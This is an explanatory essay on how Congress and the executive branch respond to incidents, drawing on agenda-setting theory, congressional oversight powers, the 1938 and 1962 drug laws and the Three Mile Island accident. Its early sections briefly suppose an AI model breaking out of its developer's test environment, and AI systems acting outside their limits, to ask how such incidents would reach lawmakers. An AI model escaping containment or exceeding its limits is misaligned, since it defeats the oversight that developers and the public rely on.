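# Political responses to AI incidents: how Congress and the White House react, and what it changes

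## How an incident reaches the agenda in Washington

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, breaks into something or acts outside its limits, or in which someone uses the system to do so. In the United States federal government, Congress can respond by questioning people, spending money and passing laws. The executive branch, made up of the president, the White House staff, and federal departments and agencies, can follow events, negotiate with companies and use its existing legal powers. Officials in both branches always face more problems than they have time for, so their response to an incident depends on whether it holds their attention, whether anyone has a proposal ready, and what the people who want to act have the legal power to do.

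### Attention, proposals and timing

Most accounts of how governments choose which problems to address start with John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed officials, congressional aides, lobbyists and researchers working on health and transportation in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon used the word agenda for the short list of problems that officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. Everyday usage is broader, and the Maricopa Community Colleges textbook chapter *Agendas and Agenda Setting* also counts whatever the news media, interest groups and the public are discussing. Under Kingdon's definition, a subject can get weeks of heavy news coverage without reaching the agenda.

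Kingdon described three "streams" that run side by side. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because an event has changed their view of it. In the policy stream, specialists write and revise proposals, sometimes for years and with no particular event in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and who holds office. A policy window is a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, making a decision possible. People who miss it "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along", as Kingdon is quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*. Because windows are short, the proposals that succeed after an event were usually written before it.

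The theory suits problems that people can understand in more than one way, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis point out in their survey of research on it. AI incidents are like this. If a model breaks out of its test environment (the closed computer system where its developer tries it out), one official may see a defective product, another a cybersecurity failure and a third a threat to national security. Each reading favours a different committee, agency and set of existing proposals.

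A focusing event is a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Kingdon had noticed that crises mattered more in transportation than in health, but the political scientist Thomas Birkland made the first systematic study of focusing events. His book *After Disaster* covered earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By his definition, the event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm later, and the harm must fall on a particular place or community. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at practically the same time, so officials and companies have no chance to prepare their account in private.

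*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) uses congressional hearings to measure attention. If an event has changed the agenda, witnesses should discuss different topics afterward, and different groups should testify. Birkland found that most focusing events changed the dominant issues in their policy area. They could also mobilize interest groups, which often tried either to widen the argument or to contain it.

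How much policy changed after a disaster depended on which groups were already organised around the issue. Earthquakes had an organised community of seismologists and engineers, who used damaging earthquakes to press their proposals for research and safer building. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and discussion after a hurricane tended to focus on relief money for the places it had hit. Oil spills had organised groups on both sides. Congress had argued about liability for spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and lawmakers passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

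Many AI incidents meet only part of Birkland's definition. The definition allows the harm to be a warning of something worse. But when a model misbehaves inside a company, the company knows first, possibly weeks before anyone in government.

### Who raises the alarm

A separate body of research, on oversight, examines how Congress learns of trouble. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways of supervising federal agencies. In police-patrol oversight, lawmakers examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative to find and deter violations. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives the annual budget hearings as an example. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine what agencies do and complain about it, and lawmakers then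 act on the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a legislature relying on alarms can cover more ground with less effort. They were replying to scholars who had seen few patrols and concluded that Congress neglected its duty.

The Congressional Research Service illustrates fire alarms with a 2014 case at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. Veterans had died while on waiting lists for care. CNN and the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general reported the problem, members of both parties investigated, and Congress passed a law.

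Electoral incentives also favor fire-alarm oversight. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's argument that oversight takes time and brings members few votes, and adds that the fire-alarm kind at least makes headlines. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committee chairs can also use it to look good to constituents and interest groups. These incentives do not explain all oversight, since Congress also does a great deal of it routinely, without any alarm.

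McCubbins and Schwartz wrote about agencies, but accidents at private companies can set off the same reaction. MacDonald and McGrath treat the congressional inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as a response to a fire alarm. Anyone can see oil on a coastline. A hospital waiting list takes more effort to see, but in 2014 patients, relatives, staff and an inspector general all had pieces of the evidence. An incident in an AI developer's test environment has no comparable witnesses, because the developer owns the model, the computers and the logs, and employs the people who can read them. Reporters can use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain government records, but not a company's files.

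That leaves few people who could raise an alarm. An employee might do so, at some risk to their career, or the company might, choosing its own wording and timing. An incident with an outside victim, such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is easier to learn about because the victim has its own evidence.

*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) formally models what a legislature can learn from an alarm. In the model, this depends on conditions such as how hard the alarm is to send and the penalty for sending a false one. Legislators can change these conditions, for example by creating a reporting duty, which is a legal obligation to tell an authority about an incident within a set time. Such a duty penalizes silence by the one party that is sure to know about the incident.

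### What Congress can do

Congress has some tools for getting information and others for making rules. The mildest way to get information is the staff briefing, where people from a company or agency meet with lawmakers' aides, usually in private, and choose what to tell them. Briefings and other voluntary contacts rarely make the news, yet the Congressional Research Service calls such informal methods the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations.

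Holding a classified briefing keeps the information secret but gives Congress no extra power to compel disclosure. Under the executive order on classification, officials may classify only information that the federal government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own incident report does not become secret just because it is alarming. Members of Congress do not need a security clearance, though their aides do. Members must still have a "need to know", and the executive branch has asserted that it has the final say on whether they do. According to the Congressional Research Service, classification alone is probably not a legal ground for refusing Congress. In practice, committees negotiate access, for instance by agreeing to read documents at an agency's secure site or to accept redactions. Lawmakers who learn something this way cannot use it in public to build support for a bill.

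An oversight letter is a written request for information. Members of Congress often publish their letters, which puts some pressure on recipients, but there is no penalty for ignoring one. Many recipients answer, at least in part. The Supreme Court observed in 1927 that such requests often fail and that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete".

Hearings put the questions on record. Committees often take testimony under oath, and a hearing needs only two members present in a House committee and one under Senate rules. Witnesses can refuse to incriminate themselves, but they have no right to introduce evidence or cross-examine anyone. A committee can also use depositions, in which its lawyers question a witness under oath and in private. Depositions suit technical subjects because the lawyers can find out before a hearing who knows the facts.

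The subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, is the strongest of these tools. It must fall within the committee's jurisdiction and serve a legislative purpose, which courts read broadly to include any subject on which Congress could legislate. A recipient who wants to contest a subpoena generally cannot go to court to block it in advance, and has to refuse to comply and then defend the refusal.

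Enforcing a congressional subpoena can be slow. The full House or Senate can refer a refusal to the Justice Department as criminal contempt, a misdemeanour that carries a fine and up to a year in prison. The executive branch then decides whether to prosecute, and a conviction punishes the witness but may not produce the documents. The chamber can instead ask a federal court to order compliance, which may take a long time but is more likely to get the information.

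Companies sometimes object that the material Congress requests is confidential. The Trade Secrets Act forbids federal officials to disclose business secrets, but the Congressional Research Service finds nothing in the act's history to show that it was meant to keep those secrets from Congress. A company that wants to cooperate but fears breaking a duty of confidentiality can receive a "friendly subpoena" as legal cover.

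Only a statute can create a lasting duty for companies, such as reporting, along with penalties and an agency to enforce it. The process can start with a discussion draft, which is the text of a possible bill that a member or committee circulates for comment. An introduced bill has a number and goes to a committee, but it binds no one. Most bills get no further, and all unfinished ones lapse when the two-year Congress ends. To become a statute, a bill needs the approval of both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

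### What the minority party cannot do

The majority party in each chamber controls most of these tools because committee chairs come from the majority. In the House, most chairs can issue a subpoena on their own, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, the committee's senior minority member. Senate chairs normally need the ranking member's consent, except on the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee.

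Ranking members and ordinary members cannot open an official investigation, call an official hearing or issue a subpoena, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* explains. They may call some of their own witnesses at a hearing the majority has scheduled, and each member of a House committee gets up to five minutes with each witness. Otherwise they can write letters asking for voluntary cooperation. The law firm King &amp; Spalding notes that minority leaders on committees have held public roundtables instead of hearings. House members can also propose a resolution of inquiry, which formally requests information from the executive branch, but even an adopted resolution lacks the legal force of a subpoena.

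Senators in the minority have more leverage, because they can delay unrelated business until they get an answer. A law also lets any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, request information from executive agencies, but not from companies. Courts have not settled whether members can enforce such a request. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that they had standing to sue, but the Supreme Court vacated the decision after the members dropped their case.

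From November 2025 to December 2026, Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so Democrats who wrote to an AI company could not back their letter with a subpoena unless a Republican committee chair agreed to issue one.

### What the executive branch can do

The White House can act faster than Congress. Its lightest response is monitoring, in which officials follow an event and receive reports on it, without necessarily using any legal power. A stronger response is to negotiate commitments from companies. In July 2023, for example, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. A voluntary framework turns such promises into a procedure that companies agree to follow although no law requires it. Companies can accept one quickly, partly because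 they can leave it with few consequences.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can set deadlines, move staff and change what the government buys, but it cannot impose duties on private companies unless the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. The Supreme Court confirmed this limit in 1952, when it struck down President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills. Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden signed a long one on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

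The executive branch has the most power when it acts under an existing statute. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain technology goes to foreigners. Such orders bind companies immediately and need no vote. But Congress wrote these laws with factories, weapons and shipments in mind, so officials who apply them to an AI model have to argue that the old wording covers it.

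### Who informs lawmakers

Few members of Congress can judge a technical incident for themselves, so their judgment depends heavily on whom they ask. The best evidence comes from *How Are Politicians Informed?*, in which Ban, Park and You sorted 755,540 witnesses from 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018 by employer. Federal officials made up 25 per cent. Corporations, trade associations and farming interests together supplied about 17 per cent, and think tanks and universities 8.5 per cent. The number of witnesses peaked in the 1970s and has since fallen to roughly a fifth of that level.

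Ban and colleagues also used transcripts of testimony to House committees from 1997 to 2016 to count words associated with analysis rather than anecdote or personal experience. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, while private citizens and religious organisations used the lowest. The gap was modest, at about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923, and counting words cannot establish whether the analysis was right.

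Congressional committees invite relatively more officials, researchers and corporations to hearings when there is no bill under consideration. Once they are considering a particular bill, they shift towards labour unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose reactions help them judge whether the bill can pass. After an AI incident, this pattern would bring companies in while lawmakers are still working out what happened and have not yet committed to a remedy.

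Party control also affects who testifies. When the president's party does not control the House, the share of federal officials among witnesses falls by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rises by about two. The drop in officials is concentrated on subjects the president has made a priority. In another study, Ban, Park and You (2022) found that partisan incentives affect how much officials tell Congress and how good the information is.

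Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on scientific matters, and the new Republican majority in the House eliminated its funding in 1995. Ban and colleagues found that the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities then fell by at least 24 per cent relative to its earlier level on the House's science and energy committees, which had used the office most. This is probably because finding and preparing an expert witness also takes expertise, and the office's staff had been helping with that. All of these figures describe hearings. Private briefings, where much of the information about an AI incident is shared, leave no comparable record.

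### Famous disasters and forgotten ones

A serious objection to reasoning from cases in this field is that people remember the disasters that came before a law and forget most of the others. Anyone who starts from the famous ones will therefore find that disasters lead to laws, whatever the true rate. They will also tend to credit an event with a law that was already close to passing.

The usual reply is to compare the famous event with similar events that changed nothing. Birkland's definition helps because it identifies events by their features, before anyone knows the consequences, which is why he called them *potential* focusing events. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, stresses that such events have different effects at different times and in different policy areas. The events compared can be very similar. For example, the same kind of valve that stuck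 open in the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, with no comparable reaction in Washington.

This comparison is harder to make for AI. A nuclear plant has to report such a failure to a regulator, so researchers can find Davis-Besse in the files. An AI incident that a company noticed, fixed and never disclosed is missing from the count. Because such incidents change no laws, leaving them out makes incidents as a whole look more influential than they are.

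## Drug poisonings and the laws of 1938 and 1962

Histories of American drug regulation usually attribute the laws of 1938 and 1962 to drug disasters. In autumn 1937 a liquid medicine killed about a hundred people, and the following June Congress barred companies from selling a new drug until they had submitted evidence that it was safe. In July 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, and by October Congress also required proof that drugs worked. Both laws began as bills that senators had introduced before the harm became widely known. Comparing those bills with the final laws shows which clauses Congress added in response to the disasters and which had already been proposed.

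### The bill that stalled

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government act only after a product was on sale, and it did not prohibit harmful drugs. A lethal medicine could stay on the market if it met its own stated strength and its label was not false, according to David Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Cavers, a law professor, helped to draft a replacement bill in the spring of 1933 with officials of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then part of the Department of Agriculture. He admitted that this made him a biased judge of the bill.

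Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the bill on 12 June 1933. It would have banned drugs that were dangerous when used as the label directed, extended the law to cosmetics and medical devices, and given the FDA power over advertising. It did not require drugs to be approved before sale. The drafters kept to the FDA's existing role of catching violations afterwards. Cavers thought licensing would have protected consumers much better but had no political chance, and he doubted that the science of the time could support it.

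Even without licensing, the bill had many opponents. The Proprietary Association, which represented makers of packaged medicines, wanted to limit the FDA's power to seize the same product in many places at once. Publishers feared losing advertising revenue. Apple growers objected to binding limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticide sprays left on fruit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed advertising, did not want to share the job.

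The Senate passed a weakened bill in May 1935, and the House passed its own version in June 1936. The two chambers then deadlocked over which agency should control advertising, and the House voted down a compromise by 190 to 70. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House had still not acted on it by autumn.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new and effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and doctors had been giving it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance.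 The law did not require a test for toxicity and nobody did one, although medical journals had already published evidence that the solvent damaged the kidneys.

Massengill sent out the first shipments in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the solvent as the poison and issued a public warning. The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October from a physician in New York. When its inspectors reached Massengill, the company already knew of the deaths and had sent more than 1,000 telegrams asking for the product back, without mentioning that it could kill. The FDA insisted that the company send stronger ones. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists then went through sales slips and questioned salesmen, druggists and families. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons made.

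The FDA had a weak legal basis for these seizures. It charged misbranding in all 25, because "elixir" means a solution in alcohol and this product contained none. Ballentine notes that the agency would have had no authority to recover the product if Massengill had called it a "solution".

*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) puts the death toll at 105. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* breaks this down into 71 adults and 34 children. Cavers, writing within months of the law's passage, could say only that at least 73 people had died, and perhaps more than 90.

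On 16 November the Senate directed the Department of Agriculture to report on the deaths, and the House also asked for a report. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, included a bereaved mother's letter and a photograph in his reply, and said a better law could have prevented the deaths, according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, complained publicly that his agency had to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding".

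### What the deaths added in 1938

Cavers thought it "quite possible" that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had already passed any of the earlier versions of Copeland's bill. Those versions would have let the FDA seize the elixir as a dangerous drug, whatever it was called, but only after someone had noticed that it was killing people.

Copeland therefore introduced a separate bill on new drugs in late 1937, and Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a fuller one in the House. The Senate passed Copeland's bill without debate on 5 May 1938. The House committee added Chapman's text to the main bill with minor changes.

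The new clause covered any drug that qualified experts did not yet generally recognise as safe for its labelled use. The manufacturer had to send the Secretary of Agriculture its safety studies, the drug's ingredients and composition, a description of how it would make the drug, and the proposed label. The Secretary could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe, and the company could appeal to a federal court. If the Secretary did nothing for 60 days, the application took effect, although he could extend the period to 180 days. The clause came into force when the president signed the act, but most of the act took effect a year later.

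The other main provisions had a longer history:

| Provision | When it entered the bill | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety application before a new drug goes on sale | After the 1937 deaths | Enacted |
| Ban on drugs that are dangerous when used as labelled | June 1933 | Enacted |
| Directions for use on drug labels | June 1933 | Enacted, with a duty to warn of dangerous uses |
| Coverage of cosmetics and medical devices | June 1933 | Enacted, except for soap |
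| Full formula on the labels of drugs not listed in official reference books | June 1933 | Reduced to a list of active ingredients, with amounts for 19 named drugs |
| Several official quality grades for each food | June 1933 | Dropped in 1934 |
| FDA control of advertising | June 1933 | Lost to the FTC in March 1938 |

The FDA lost the dispute over who would control advertising five months after the poisonings, when sympathy for the agency should have been at its height. Clarence Lea, who chaired the House committee handling the bill, settled it by putting food and drug advertising into a separate bill that strengthened the FTC. Members who wanted heavier fines for false advertisements were also outvoted. The apple growers won a concession that spring too, when the House committee added a procedure that would have let any of more than 80 federal district courts block a regulation nationwide.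 Wallace wrote that keeping the 1906 law would be better than accepting this procedure, and House and Senate negotiators softened it before final passage. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938.

### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

The next major drug bill began with hearings on the price of medicines, which Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, chair of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened in 1959. Upjohn, for example, made the diabetes drug Orinase for about one cent a tablet and sold it for 14 cents, a price it based on competing treatments such as insulin (Wilkening, 2019, *The price of pills*). Kefauver blamed patents, which in the United States protected individual molecules as well as the processes for making them. A company could alter a molecule slightly, patent the result and advertise it to doctors as an advance.

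After 17 months of hearings, Kefauver introduced S. 1552. The bill would have given a company exclusive rights to a new drug for three years, then required it to license the drug to competitors for a fee of eight per cent. New drugs would have had to work better than older ones. The bill would also have given the FDA authority to judge whether drugs were effective and their advertising was true, and required simple generic names alongside brand names.

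Drug companies ran advertisements in popular magazines and attacked the bill as a step toward communism. The American Medical Association, which depended heavily on drug advertising in its journal, argued that only practising doctors could judge whether a drug worked. *The New England Journal of Medicine* supported most of the bill but questioned the patent rules. Kefauver refused to remove anything from the bill, so he lost the Kennedy administration's support, and most senators came to see the bill as too broad.

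Meanwhile, the William S. Merrell Company had applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, distrusted its safety data and kept asking for more, as Global Health NOW describes. The clause Congress had added after the elixir deaths allowed her to do this. Merrell withdrew the application once it became clear the drug caused severe birth defects.

The 1938 law left a gap, however, because it let companies give an unapproved drug to qualified investigators if they labelled it experimental. Merrell had sent thalidomide to about 1,200 American doctors, and Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* estimates that 20,000 patients took it. The FDA linked the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States, and there were more than 10,000 such births worldwide.

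Few Americans knew any of this until 15 July 1962, when *The Washington Post* published Morton Mintz's article on Kelsey's refusal. The FDA began a national search for leftover thalidomide, and Kennedy warned at a press conference that people might have the drug at home. Congress took up Kefauver's bill again in revised form, with sections the FDA had drafted to prevent a similar disaster. Both chambers passed it unanimously in early October, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October. The law became known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, after Kefauver and its House co-sponsor, Oren Harris.

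Thalidomide most clearly changed the wording of the 1962 law by tightening control over experimental drugs. Congress also ended the rule that approved a drug automatically after 60 days unless officials like Kelsey acted in time.

The best-known clause of the 1962 law came from Kefauver's earlier bill. It required manufacturers to show through "adequate and well controlled investigations" that a drug was effective, but no longer that it was better than existing drugs. This requirement would not have addressed the danger of thalidomide, which harmed fetuses regardless of how well it worked as a sedative. The disaster led Congress to pass the clause even though it had been written for another purpose. Congress also adopted Kefauver's proposal to transfer oversight of drug advertising to the FDA, which restored part of what the agency had lost in 1938.

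The final law omitted compulsory licensing and the other measures against high prices. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, likewise finds that Congress removed most of the provisions on price competition. However, the FDA could now re-examine drugs already on sale, and it removed most fixed combinations of antibiotics, which were among Kefauver's targets. The new trials also lengthened drug development, and in 1984 Congress compensated manufacturers with longer patent protection. Wilkening points out that this was the opposite of what Kefauver had wanted.

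### How a tragedy becomes a statute

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, use the 1938 act to test what they call the tragedy narrative of regulation. In this narrative, a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market, the public becomes angry, and elected officials respond with a law. The main alternative, capture theory, holds that regulation tends to serve the industry it covers. Carpenter and Sin drew on the records of the FDA, congressional committees and the American Medical Association, and on Copeland's papers.

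Daniel Carpenter developed his answer in a later book, *Reputation and Power*. According to a summary in the magazine Asterisk, the main force behind both laws was the FDA and its allies in Congress, who shaped the public account of each crisis, rather than the catastrophes alone.

There is little evidence of a broad public outcry behind the 1938 act. Newspapers and radio stations warned people about the elixir, but Cavers found that the bill never attracted wide attention. *The New York Times* put it on the front page once in five years, and only because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the act passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill. National women's organisations pressed for it steadily, but they had been doing so since 1933. Public alarm better explains the 1962 law, when a bill that had lacked a majority passed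 unanimously within three months of a newspaper story.

So much was ready because the agency had lobbied. FDA officials helped to write the 1933 bill, and Campbell may have started the effort. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, writes that Campbell called on Rexford Tugwell, the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, early that year, but Cavers credits Tugwell with raising the subject. Federal law forbade the agency to spend money on influencing Congress, so it gathered dangerous and fraudulent products that it could not act against under the 1906 act and put them in an exhibit that visitors called the "Chamber of Horrors".

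Yet this campaign had failed for four years before the elixir, and it failed again on advertising afterwards, when the FTC lobbied harder. Asterisk reports that the FDA had wanted the power to approve drugs for some time. If so, it did not get that power into Copeland's bill until late 1937, and the deaths are the obvious reason it succeeded then. Carpenter's account therefore explains how officials used the policy window better than it explains why the window opened.

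Industry interests explain much of what was cut from both bills. Cavers thought companies in the 1930s held back from defeating reform outright because a public victory might lose them their customers' trust, so they preferred a narrow law that would look adequate. According to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP), pharmacy magazines mostly blamed doctors or manufacturers after the poisonings, and one wrote that there was "no excuse" for using the solvent. That made it hard to defend the sale of untested drugs. But capture theory does not easily explain the main result, which is that both laws required tests manufacturers had previously been free to skip.

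The effect of each disaster also depends on what Congress would have done without it. Cavers saw little doubt at any point after 1933 that some food and drug law would pass, so the elixir's most certain effect is the new-drug clause. Kefauver's bill had no such prospects in early 1962, and it probably would not have passed without thalidomide.

Deaths alone were not enough to produce the 1938 approval requirement. In his statement on the elixir, Campbell recalled that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had been killing and blinding people for several years. Those injuries continued while Copeland's bill was before Congress, yet the bill still contained no approval requirement. The elixir deaths were much closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event because they came within a few weeks and from a single product.

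## Three Mile Island, 1979

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody and had little or no measurable effect on health. Yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* credits it with more influence on nuclear regulation than any other single event. The commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, already had the power to impose conditions on every plant in the country, so it could make most of the changes without waiting for Congress. The plants' owners also set up their own organization to inspect them.

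### The accident

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Pressure rose in the separate circuit that cooled the reactor core, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. The valve then stuck open, although a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. As cooling water drained away, the operators misread their instruments, thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but very little radioactive material escaped apart from gases that the body does not absorb. J. Samuel Walker, the NRC's historian, writes in *Three Mile Island* (2004) that a team from three federal agencies estimated the highest off-site dose at less than 100 millirems, a fifth of the annual limit. The team expected about one extra cancer death among people living within fifty miles.

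### Five days of conflicting reports

The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed), did not reach the NRC until 7.45 that morning, and the White House learned of the accident at 9.15. For the next two days state and federal officials depended on bad telephone connections and on a company that did not understand the condition of its reactor.

On Friday 30 March, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff near Washington heard of a radiation reading of 1,200 millirems an hour and recommended an evacuation. A helicopter crew had taken the reading directly above a vent, but the staff thought it came from outside the plant. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, told his colleagues that he and the governor, Richard Thornburgh, were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". Thornburgh advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. President Carter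 sent Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, as his representative, which gave the government a single spokesman at the plant.

The next day Hendrie told reporters that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might become flammable, and that people within twenty miles might have to leave. Carter, who had trained in the navy's nuclear programme, toured the control room on Sunday while NRC engineers were still arguing about the bubble. That afternoon the other commissioners were ready to recommend evacuating everyone within two miles, but Hendrie told them the bubble contained no free oxygen and could not burn. The agency's staff had spent two days estimating how bad an explosion would be before asking whether one was possible, and one official told the commissioners that the agency needed chemists.

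### What the hearings found

Congress held its first hearing on 4 April, a week after the accident, when the reactor was not yet fully shut down. Senator Edward Kennedy's health subcommittee questioned Hendrie about the confusion. Senator Richard Schweiker, a Pennsylvania Republican, said he was "appalled", and Hendrie denied that the NRC had covered anything up. The senators could show that the response had gone badly, but they still lacked the evidence to explain the accident.

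Committees achieved more when they asked for documents. The NRC had taped its closed meetings during the crisis and handed over the transcripts when Congress demanded them. Staff of Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House Interior Committee, gave them straight to reporters. Many of the resulting stories accused the NRC and the White House of playing down the danger. Walker thinks these stories caricatured officials who were trying to avoid spreading rumours, but he was writing as the NRC's historian. Among nearby residents, approval of the government's handling of the accident fell from 69 per cent in April 1979 to 32 per cent the following March, and the transcripts probably contributed to this loss of trust.

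### The Kemeny Commission

Carter announced an independent inquiry on 5 April and created it by executive order six days later. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission, had six months from its first meeting to report. The order directed it to investigate the technical causes, the company's role, emergency planning, the NRC's licensing and enforcement, and the information given to the public. Full-time executive branch employees were barred from membership, and the White House also avoided appointing people with strong views for or against nuclear power. The chairman, John Kemeny, was a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. The other members included a professor of nuclear engineering, a governor, a trade union president, a sociologist and a resident of Middletown, the town nearest the plant.

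The executive order directed federal agencies to give the commission information, but it could not compel Met Ed or Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, to do so. Congress then passed a law, which Carter signed on 23 May, that let the commission issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. The commission held only 12 days of public hearings, but its staff, which grew to more than 60 people, took more than 150 depositions and went through hundreds of thousands of pages of documents.

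The commission used the depositions and documents to trace the accident back to warnings in 1977 and 1978. At Davis-Besse in 1977, an operator had noticed the stuck valve in time and closed a backup. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then warned colleagues in a memo that operators who made the same mistakes at higher power could damage the core, but the company sent its customers no new instructions. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer with the Tennessee Valley Authority, had separately described how the water level in one tank could mislead operators about the amount of coolant in the core. Both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had drafts of his analysis but did not act on them.

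The operators had made serious errors, but the companies and the NRC had trained them poorly and had not passed on what they knew. The commission concluded that the "basic problems are people-related" and that, without the human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. It also judged that the NRC, as then organised, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. A hearing focused on what Hendrie had said during the crisis was unlikely to uncover a problem that had begun before Unit 2 entered service.

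Even with subpoenas, the commission did not learn that much of the core had melted. Nobody could look inside the reactor until engineers lowered a camera into it in 1982, and strong evidence of melting came only in 1985. Access to evidence also did not settle every dispute about who had known what. Henry Myers, Udall's science adviser, concluded that Met Ed had withheld significant information on the first day. The NRC's special inquiry found no direct evidence that it had done so deliberately, and two of the five commissioners remained unconvinced.

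Kemeny submitted 44 nonbinding recommendations on 30 October 1979. A proposal to halt new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of the commission. The U.S. Congress record of the committees' joint hearing on the findings lists Kemeny and seven other commissioners as witnesses, so lawmakers could question people who had spent months studying the evidence.

### What the government changed

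White House staff supported 38 of the recommendations. They opposed the most controversial one, replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, partly because important members of Congress did not want it. They also worried that Kennedy or Governor Jerry Brown of California would use opposition to nuclear power against Carter in the 1980 election. On 7 December Carter announced a compromise that kept the commission but strengthened its chairman, and he removed Hendrie from the chair. The reorganisation took effect in October 1980 and gave the chairman clear authority in an emergency.

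The NRC had meanwhile stopped issuing construction permits and operating licences. Carter supported the pause but asked the agency to end it within six months. The NRC allowed low-power testing at new plants again in February 1980 and issued a full-power licence that August. Three Mile Island's undamaged first reactor had been out of service for refuelling at the time of the accident, and the NRC kept it closed until 1985. It then ran until September 2019, according to Physics Today.

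The NRC's own investigations mostly repeated the Kemeny Commission's work. The largest, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, took about 270 depositions, cost $3 million and described the NRC as "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all". One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, thought most of its recommendations were familiar. However, a separate task force led by the NRC engineer Roger Mattson had produced urgent technical proposals within three months of its creation, well before the Kemeny Commission reported.

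In November 1980 the NRC issued a consolidated list of changes that plants had to make. Each plant needed an instrument that showed directly whether the relief valve was open, better ways to detect a loss of cooling, and an engineer on each shift to advise the operators. Other items covered hydrogen control, radiation monitoring, training and emergency centres. The NRC could enforce these requirements because no plant could operate without its licence. The agency also installed direct telephone lines from each plant to its headquarters and created an office to look for warnings in reports from operating reactors, which nobody had done effectively after Davis-Besse. It expanded an existing programme, begun in 1977, that placed resident inspectors at the plants full-time.

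Emergency planning caused more trouble because it involved state and local governments. The NRC quickly adopted a ten-mile zone for direct exposure to radiation and a fifty-mile zone for contaminated food. A joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed those distances in December 1978, three months before the accident. It was harder to decide what to do if a state or county refused to write a plan. Requiring one would let local officials block a reactor, but in July 1979 the Senate voted narrowly, three times, against having the NRC write plans for unwilling states.

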